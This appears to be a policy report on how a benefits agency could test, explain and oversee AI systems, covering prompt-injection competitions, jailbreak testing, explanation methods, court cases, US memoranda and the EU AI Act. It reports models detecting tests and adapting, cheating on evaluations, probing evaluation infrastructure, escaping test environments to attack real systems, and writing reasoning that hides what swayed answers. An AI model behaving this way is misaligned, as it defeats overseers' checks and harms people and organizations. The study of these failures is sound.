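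Participants kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the competition, so they were apparently not running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave them more help than most real attackers would have, including a view of the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for. The researchers therefore describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks in a single exchange. They did not study attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

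If attempts were independent, these success rates would give an attacker the following chances of at least one success:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the limit after 3,000 clean tests) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

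The most resistant model in the competition would be fairly safe against someone who can send ten letters but almost certain to fail against someone who can send a thousand. The agency could limit how many letters the agent will process from one claimant, although a fraud ring with many stolen identities would get around that.

Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are out of date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition is now recurring and had held several more rounds by August. Dziemian and colleagues argue for regular rounds because attackers and defenders both improve quickly, so a fixed set of attacks soon provides little information about current models.

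### Whether testing and repair lower the risk

Some evidence suggests that systems are getting harder to break. AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI still found some weakness in every system it tested. CAISI also found that the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the new attacks raised the success rate to 81%.

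Both findings fit the idea that repairs work against the attacks that prompted them and help less against new ones. But neither isolates the effect of repair, because developers change many things between models. A better experiment would have the same testers attack repaired and unrepaired copies of one model, using attacks the repair team had never seen. Another reason for caution is a study, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, that got around 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one.

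Testing can at least make attacks harder. If a weakness takes hours to find instead of minutes, some attackers will give up, and Vassilev and colleagues consider this a real benefit even where no defence is complete. It helps most against casual fraud and least against a foreign intelligence service with plenty of time.

Repairs can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Training a model to resist attacks often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs and can make its results less fair. If this training raised the false-flag rate of the benefits agency's fraud model from 2.5% to 3%, the agency would flag 4,950 more honest claims a year. It should therefore repeat its ordinary accuracy tests after every security repair.

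### Models that suspect a test

Language models increasingly recognize that they may be in a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains the risk that a model that notices a test will give the answers evaluators expect, then act differently in daily use. Drawing on pre-release tests, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

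When a model mentions that it may be in a test, the agency can no longer assume that its tests resemble live use, although the model may not behave differently because of its suspicion. Suppose the agency's agent passes 3,000 tests but shows suspicion in 90% of them. If the agency counts only the other 300, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The true rate could be higher still, since a model may suspect a test without saying so.

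This problem does not affect systems like the agency's fraud model, which gives the same claim fields the same score whether or not anyone is testing it. For language models, testers can make the simulation more convincing by fixing inconsistent data and odd tool responses that could reveal it. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use and has other AI agents look for misbehaviour. An agency could similarly review a random sample of the agent's real work after deployment, but it would find some failures only after they had affected claimants.

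Models can also distort a test by cheating, because a score gained that way is poor evidence of their ability to do the task. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, but the monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the number detected as a lower bound. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure, but did no damage.

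### Tests that reached real systems

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organizations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

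A model might behave well in a test because it has detected signs of one. It might also attack a real system that it has mistaken for part of the test. This could happen if testers tell the model that it is in a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet.

AISI had an incident of its own during a cybersecurity evaluation. It had given agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reconsidered their design. AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

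These incidents show a trade-off for testers, because the features that make a test realistic, such as live websites and working accounts, also let a model do real damage. A sealed environment is safer, but a model may more easily recognize it as a test. The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover such incidents, from preparation to reporting. The benefits agency could probably manage with a sealed copy of its system, with invented claimants and a payment service that moves no money, because its agent needs only a few tools and they are fairly easy to imitate.

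### What a bound is good for

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks can only support an upper bound on how common weaknesses are, under assumptions that an attacker will try to break. Ruling out weaknesses would require a proof. Formal verification can prove that some neural networks resist small changes to their inputs, but it takes a lot of computation and does not yet scale to the large models in use. A "small change" to a claimant's letter would also be hard to define.

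A bound is still useful for choosing between systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants broke all 13 models, but that the models differed sharply and the more capable ones were not always more secure. An agency that bought the model with the best general test scores could end up with one of the least secure. The comparison isn't perfect, because participants chose which models to attack and most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off. But participants couldn't see the models' names, most models faced a similar number of attackers, and a 17-fold difference over so many attempts is too large to be chance.

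A bound also helps an agency decide what access to grant. Suppose the benefits agency's agent receives 1,000 hostile letters a year. About five would work at a success rate of 0.5%, and about 85 at 8.5%. If the agent can only save drafts for a caseworker to check, even 85 bad drafts may be tolerable. If it can change bank details and each success diverts $1,200, the expected loss is $6,000 a year at the lower rate and $102,000 at the higher. Even the lower figure is an underestimate, because an attacker whose letter works once will send it again. The agency therefore needs controls outside the model to limit what the agent can do, whichever model it buys.

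NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organization. Its guidance on agents was still at an early stage in January 2026, when it asked in the Federal Register (2026) for information on how to secure them. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. Following that advice, the benefits agency would let its agent draft replies after 3,000 clean tests but would require a separate check before the agent could change a bank account.

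## What explanation tools reveal about a decision

When the benefits agency stops a payment, the claimant will want to know why. If the decision is based on a model's score, the agency needs either a model that people can understand or a separate tool that explains the score. M-25-21 requires neither, and the available tools provide narrower explanations than the one the claimant wants.

### NIST's four principles

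Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report known as IR 8312, set out four properties for AI that has to be explainable:

1. **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
2. **Meaningful:** the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
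4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no quality standard for explanations, so a letter reading "our system found risk factors in your claim" would satisfy it. The next two principles can conflict. A complete description of the fraud model might contain thousands of numbers that no claimant could use, while a one-line summary leaves out much of what produced the score. Phillips and colleagues accept some simplification, comparing it to how a neuroscience professor describes the same finding differently to peers and to undergraduates.

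Researchers usually call the third property faithfulness, and it doesn't depend on whether the decision was right. A faithful explanation of a wrong decision is often the most useful kind, because it shows the claimant where the mistake occurred. An unfaithful one might lead the claimant to correct a fact that didn't affect the decision.

The knowledge limits principle matters when a case is unlike those the model learned from. If the agency trained its fraud model on people with steady wages, the model may be unreliable for a taxi driver whose income changes every week, and should return no score. Phillips and colleagues found little research on how to test whether a system recognizes such cases. IR 8312 does not require agencies to apply any of the four principles.

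### Dividing up a score

People can read some models directly. A points score might add three points for an income mismatch, two for a new address and one for a late form, and flag any claim with five or more. A claimant with the first two signals can add up the points, see why the agency flagged the claim and work out that correcting either one would clear it. This explanation is faithful because it is the same rule the model uses. People can read small decision trees and simple regression formulas in much the same way.

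A model that combines hundreds of fields in complicated ways is too hard to follow this way. Agencies can instead use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. Many of these methods only require sending the model inputs and looking at its outputs.

Shapley values are among the most widely used, through a tool called SHAP. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose the fraud model gives these scores, and the agency flags any claim at 50 or above:

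| Signals in the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Income mismatch only | 30 |
| New address only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

A claimant with both signals scores 50 points more than one with neither. To divide the 50 points, the method adds the signals one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes:

| Order | Added by the mismatch | Added by the address |
|---|---|---|
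| Mismatch first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Address first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The mismatch gets 30 points and the address 20, which add up to the 50. With n signals there are n! possible orders. For 20 signals that is about 2.4 quintillion orders, so software usually has to estimate the averages.

On its own, the mismatch adds 20 points and the address adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when both are present, and the method splits them equally. The arithmetic is exact here, but a claimant who reads "new address: 20 points" would not learn that half of those points depend on the mismatch.

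The 30 points also don't show whether the claimant cheated. The mismatch could come from undeclared work or from an employer's typing error, and the Shapley value would be the same. It describes how the model used the facts it received. Someone still has to find out whether those facts are true and whether they justify stopping a payment.

### Why methods disagree

LIME, another common tool, runs the model on cases similar to the claimant's, fits a simple formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally the smallest one, that would have changed the decision. For example, the agency could tell the claimant that it would not have flagged the claim if the two income figures had matched.

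These methods can produce different explanations of the same score. The second row of the table below is based on a comparison between the claimant and somebody who has also just moved, and the LIME row is based on a formula fitted only to the cases that share at least one of the claimant's two signals.

| Method | Income mismatch | New address |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a claim with neither signal | 30 points | 20 points |
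| Shapley values, compared with a claimant who has also just moved | 40 points | 0 points |
| LIME, using only the nearest cases | 40 points | 30 points |
| Counterfactual | Without it, the score is 20 and there is no flag | Without it, the score is 30 and there is no flag |

Every row is correct. The rows differ because each method is used to answer a different question, and the person who sets up the tool chooses the question, often by accepting the software's defaults. For an appeal, the counterfactual is probably the most useful. If the claimant can prove that the mismatch was an error, the score falls by 40 points, not by the 30 that the first row assigns to it. But a counterfactual can also mislead, because an agency could truthfully mention only the address and leave out the larger factor.

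Real models produce the same problem on a larger scale. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six post-hoc methods on four real datasets, including criminal justice and credit records. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most to a prediction. Many of the data scientists questioned for the study settled such conflicts with ad hoc rules, such as preferring a familiar tool. An agency that picks its method after seeing the results could therefore choose the explanation that is easiest to defend.

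Phillips and colleagues review several ways to check faithfulness. In one, the tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and sees whether the output changes more than when they remove other features. The agency could run that check on a few thousand past claims before relying on a tool. The check is weaker against deliberate deception, because researchers have shown that a developer can make a biased model produce innocent-looking explanations.

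### The stated reasoning of language models

A language model can explain a decision in fluent English, which makes it look like a better source than a list of point values. Many recent models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A caseworker could assume that this reasoning records how the model reached its conclusion.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes, the hint evidently made a difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than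 the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a user's suggested answer and clues in metadata. They influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. Acknowledgment of the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted acknowledgment better than its size did.

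Acknowledgment also varied with the kind of hint, averaging 53.9% across the 12 models for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. These hints worry a benefits agency most, because case files are full of opinions. A caseworker's note might read, "I'm fairly sure this one is lying." If the note tips a language model towards recommending refusal, the model may still explain its recommendation by citing bank statements, without mentioning the note.

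Young also searched for keywords about the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, including mentions of the hints. Either way, an agency that keeps only the final answer loses much of the evidence. Even the reasoning passage may not show when the model settled on its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning as if they had not.

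These percentages are uncertain because they depend on how acknowledgment is judged. When Young applied three methods of judging it to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on hints about a user's opinion two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance. The percentages also may not apply to benefit claims, which are unlike exam questions with planted clues. Still, the experiments establish that plausible accounts often omit a factor that changed the answer.

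Some researchers argue that written reasoning is still valuable for monitoring. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a perfect record of a model's computation from text that tends to reveal bad behaviour. A monitor that catches most plans to cheat is worth having. But a claimant appealing a decision needs the account of that particular decision to be right. If a model's accounts are faithful 90% of the time, the claimant can't tell whether theirs is in the other 10%.

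An appeal officer can test the effect of the caseworker's note more directly by running the model many times with and without it. This requires the agency to have logged the inputs well enough to replay the decision. If the model recommends refusal in 80 of 100 runs with the note and 30 of 100 without it, the note had a large effect, whatever the written explanation contains. However, the officer has to suspect that the note mattered before they would think to test it.

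### Reading a model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine the numbers inside a model instead of the text it writes. This field is called interpretability, and for years much of its research aimed to explain completely how a model works in terms of understandable parts.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

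Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot.

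The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Two copies of a model might use a phrase in a way that helps the reconstruction but means something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

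Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Text translations of internal activity already help Anthropic monitor its models, but Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

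Cammarata is more optimistic about full understanding, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that neural networks are hopelessly tangled. Researchers could make sense of almost no individual neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, an agency would still need to know how thousands of understandable neurons combined to produce a particular recommendation about a claimant.

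These methods also need access to the model's internals, so an agency that rents its model would have to rely on the supplier to run the analysis and report the result.

### What explanations do to readers

Even a faithful explanation helps only if it improves the reader's decisions. The hope is that an investigator who sees the reasons for a flag will accept the good reasons and reject the bad ones.

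Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with AI in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

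That pattern would be harmful at the benefits agency, where about three in four flags are wrong. If explanations made investigators 10 percentage points more likely to accept any flag, the agency would stop another 800 fraudulent claims a year, but also another 2,475 honest ones.

Readable models can have a similar effect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with about 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model calculated each price and others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do. But participants who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

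Other experiments found that explanations can help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check.

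The results suggest that an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. An investigator who sees "Income mismatch: 30 points" has a reason to believe the flag but little help in testing it. With "The employer reported $2,400 for March and the claimant declared $1,900," the investigator knows which two documents to compare. None of these experiments used benefits investigators, who have more training than online participants but also face time pressure and consequences for mistakes.

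### Reasons a person can contest

People are an imperfect standard of comparison, because their explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable, according to a research review by Phillips and colleagues. Courts get around this by focusing less on an official's actual thinking than on whether the affected person received reasons they could answer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must give recipients notice of its reasons and a chance to be heard before it ends their benefits. Three later cases apply due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, to scores and formulas.

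Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, a private company. The software estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. SAS kept its method secret, and teachers could not recalculate their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial because they could not meaningfully check the ratings for errors, but he rejected their other constitutional claims. He also reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy that relies on it, and the company can keep its secret. The district settled later that year, before the claim went to trial.

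In Idaho, the state Medicaid programme used a statistical formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some people's budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. When the plaintiffs obtained it, their experts found serious faults. According to Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, the state had discarded two-thirds of its records because of errors before building the formula. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the tool set budgets arbitrarily and violated due process. A faithful explanation of each budget would not have fixed the formula, but disclosing the formula let the plaintiffs prove it was unsound.

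In *State v. Loomis* (2016), by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence after the judge had consulted a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Eric Loomis objected that the company would not reveal how it weighted its factors. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine a sentence, and that reports that include one must warn judges about the secret method and about studies suggesting that such tools may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

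The cases can be reconciled by looking at how much the number influenced each decision. In Houston and Idaho it largely determined what happened to people, while in Wisconsin the court accepted that it was one factor among several. M-25-21's "principal basis" test draws the same distinction and has the same weakness, since nobody can be sure how much a score swayed the judge who read it. The cases also have limited authority, because the Houston and Idaho rulings came from trial courts, the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts, and none of them concerned a language model.

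Post-hoc tools fit these legal demands poorly. Shapley values could have shown a Houston teacher which pupils' results lowered the rating, but not whether SAS had calculated it correctly. For the benefits agency, a letter that reads "your risk score was 60, mainly because of an income mismatch" is only slightly better than giving no reason. The claimant has something to dispute if the letter gives the two income figures, names the employer and the month, cites the rule on undeclared earnings and explains how to send payslips. An official can write that letter without any explanation tool if the evidence exists and somebody has checked it. If nobody can write it, the agency probably has no adequate reason to stop the payment.

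### What M-25-21 dropped

A claimant who doesn't know that AI played a part in a decision is unlikely to ask for an explanation of its role. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) addressed this by setting several requirements for agencies to inform people. OMB Director Russell Vought replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 and removed most of those requirements.

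| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Public description** | Inventory entry in plain language | Inventory entry, with no plain-language rule |
| **Notice to people who use a service and whom the AI is likely to affect** | Required | Not required |
| **Notice after an adverse decision** | Required for AI that affects rights | Not required |
| **Reasons for the decision** | Only where other law requires them | Only where other law requires them |
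| **Human review or appeal** | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| **Choice of a human alternative** | Where practicable, but not for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |

The third row matters most to the benefits agency. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits or a finding of fraud. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information on the right to appeal. Under M-25-21, a claimant may still have a human review and an appeal, but the agency does not have to disclose that a model flagged the claim. The claimant might then dispute the caseworker's judgment without questioning the data that set off the investigation.

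M-24-10 had weaker requirements for explanation than for notice. It only reminded agencies to follow any existing duty to explain such decisions. M-25-21 drops the reminder, but agencies must still comply with those duties. A benefits agency bound by *Goldberg*, for example, must give claimants reasons for its decisions whichever memorandum is in force.

There is little evidence on how well the notices worked. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to start giving them, and M-25-21 replaced the requirement about four months later. An agency can still send them voluntarily, and adding one sentence to a letter it already has to write would take very little work.

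### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that agencies could avoid most of these problems by using readable models. According to Phillips and colleagues, she holds that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no readable model is equally accurate. In her view, a post-hoc explanation can at best approximate the model, and it is wrong wherever the two differ.

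In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin disputes the common claim that readable models are generally less accurate. One of her best examples is a model with three short rules based on age, sex and prior offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. A defendant could check the model in under a minute, see that it uses sex, and object.

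Her argument is strongest for records with a modest number of meaningful fields, such as income, address and earlier claims. It is much weaker for X-rays, photographs and free text, where large neural networks perform far better than any short list of rules. Even with ordinary records, a complex model sometimes performs slightly better, and in a large programme that small difference affects many people.

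Suppose a readable fraud score catches 78% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2.7% of honest ones, while a more accurate model catches 80% and wrongly flags 2.5%. With the readable score, the agency would miss 200 more frauds a year and flag 1,980 more honest claimants. But if the readable score also helped investigators or claimants clear an extra 8% of the wrong flags before payment stopped, fewer honest people would lose money than under the more accurate model. The experiments on readers show that the agency can't assume such a gain, so it would have to measure it by giving investigators flags from both models and counting the errors they let through.

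Readability also helps fraudsters, since anyone who knows that a new address adds two points can delay reporting a move. Phillips and colleagues warn that explanations can expose a system's weaknesses, and that someone who collects several may learn far more than any one reveals. An agency could keep the exact weights from the public and still tell each flagged claimant which facts counted against them, though a fraud ring with many claims would gradually work out the weights.

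M-25-21 encourages agencies to prefer more explainable models but does not ask them to justify choosing an opaque one. The benefits agency could ask suppliers for that justification by having them run a readable model on the same past claims and report the difference in both kinds of error. It could also use a language model only to extract dates and amounts from claimants' letters, then use a points score to decide which claims to flag. The language model would still make mistakes, but they would be specific wrong facts, such as a March payment entered as May, which a claimant with a payslip could correct.

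## Whether human reviewers can override a system

An explanation of why the fraud model flagged a claim helps the claimant only if the investigator is able and willing to reject the flag. Human override is a person's power to reject, change or stop what an AI system does. M-25-21 requires human oversight for high-impact AI, and agencies cite human review as a reason for not classing a system as high-impact. In both cases, the government assumes that people will notice when the system is wrong and act on it.

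### Four forms of override

With approval before action, a person must agree to the system's proposed action before it happens. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* gives an example from the Internal Revenue Service, where AI rewrites tax notices in plainer language and an official checks them before the agency sends them. With supervision, the system acts without prior approval, but a person watches and can intervene. A stop switch lets a person halt the whole system, while a fail-safe halts or limits it automatically when a set condition occurs. In an appeal, a person reconsiders a decision the agency has already made.

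All four depend on the same five conditions, which differ in practice from one role to another.

| The person needs | Approval before action | Supervision | Stop switch or fail-safe | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent information** | The original records as well as the model's output | A view of what the system has done that does not come from its own reports | Outside signs of trouble, such as complaints or total payments stopped | The full file, the log and the claimant's evidence |
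| **Time** | Enough to read the file | Enough to react before an action takes effect | Enough to act before the harm spreads | Enough for a hearing, but soon enough for a claimant without income |
| **Skill** | Knowledge of the benefit rules and the model's usual errors | The ability to spot something odd after hours of routine | Knowledge of what the switch stops and what it leaves running | The ability to weigh evidence and recognize an error that affects other people |
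| **Authority** | Power to reject an output | Power to cancel an action | Power to halt a programme that others depend on | Power to reverse the decision and repay the claimant |
| **No penalty for disagreeing** | No target that treats a rejected flag as lost work | No blame for a false alarm | No blame for a shutdown that proves unnecessary | Independence from whoever made the decision |

For a fail-safe, the person concerned is whoever sets the trigger and decides when the system may restart.

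Agencies can easily overlook that reviewers need information independent of the system they are checking. If a language model's summary of a file leaves out the claimant's explanation, a caseworker who reads only the summary won't learn of it, however long they spend reviewing.

Formal authority to override a system does not ensure that reviewers will use it. From 2014, Poland used computer-generated profiles to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but in 2019 the research group AlgorithmWatch reported that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. The reasons included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

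### What M-25-21 leaves to the agency

Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". It does not define "suitable", set a minimum time for a review, or specify which of the four forms is required or who must be able to reject an output. One agency could have an official examine every file before stopping a payment, while another has a manager read a monthly report, and both could call their oversight suitable.

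The fail-safe clause in M-25-21 applies only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never had a fail-safe could argue that adding one is inconsistent with its existing practices. That reading would defeat the clause's purpose, but the memo doesn't exclude it. A footnote gives a better reason for flexibility, which is that an AI-enabled safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm would be useless if it had to wait for a person's approval. The agency must still decide who oversees such a mechanism and who is accountable for it.

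The training requirement is firmer, though the agency decides how often to repeat the training. An agency may handle appeals by extending a process it already has. This saves money and spares claimants a second procedure, but the existing appeal officers may never have seen the model's logs.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

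For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match does the most damage.

These requirements do not yet apply to most of the systems they were written for. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include public benefits. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, and attributes the delay partly to a wish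 to have technical standards ready first.

Article 14 covers more of the five conditions than M-25-21 does, but it gives overseers their powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't protect overseers whose managers think they disagree with the system too often. It also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, so a supplier could provide a working override that nobody ever uses.

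### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classifies weapons by the operator's role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected ("human in the loop"). An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person can monitor and halt it ("on the loop"). A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human involvement ("out of the loop"). The directive does not prohibit any of these categories.

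Under US policy, all autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise this judgment without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own target.

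The directive is stricter than M-25-21 about what happens when a weapon reaches its limits. Testers must check that the weapon completes an engagement within the time, area and other constraints the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need, but a fiscal 2026 law requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

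Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could operate with full autonomy and remain semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change of policy could therefore remove the operator's role without any change to the weapon.

Such a change may be under way. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until about 3 September 2026 to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. As of early December, no update appears to have been published, so the latest public version is from January 2023. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after NSPM-11, US Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision limited human judgment or shortened testing. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes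 and "take corrective action as needed", which would cover corrections made after a strike as well as before it.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets to officers. Officers could still come to approve those recommendations routinely. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports this concern from a September hearing in Washington. If the software proposes targets faster than officers can verify them, officers may approve every strike but properly check only a few.

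### The time that review takes

The benefits agency has the same problem at a slower pace. Reviewing its 32,750 flags at 30 minutes each takes about 16,400 hours a year, or the work of nine investigators. At five minutes each, it takes about 2,700 hours, which one full-time and one half-time investigator could manage. Five minutes is probably long enough to read the flag and the claimant's form, but not to call an employer.

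If the quicker reviewers correct 60% of the 24,750 wrong flags, they clear 14,850 people and leave 9,900 wrongly flagged. If half of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects another 3,960 cases, but 5,940 honest people still lose money. Claimants who are ill, have moved or have difficulty reading official letters are probably less likely to appeal.

If reviewers with 30 minutes corrected 90%, they would clear 7,425 more people than the quicker reviewers. The extra 13,600 hours come to less than two hours for each of those people. The 60% and 90% are invented, however, and an agency can't assume that more time leads to more corrections. It has to find out how well its own reviewers do, and research on human oversight gives good reason to doubt that they do well by default.

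### How often people catch errors

Some of the best-known evidence of automation bias comes from simulated flying. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students a computer aid that was usually right, while others used only the instruments. When the aid missed an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% of responses followed it, even though the other instruments contradicted it.

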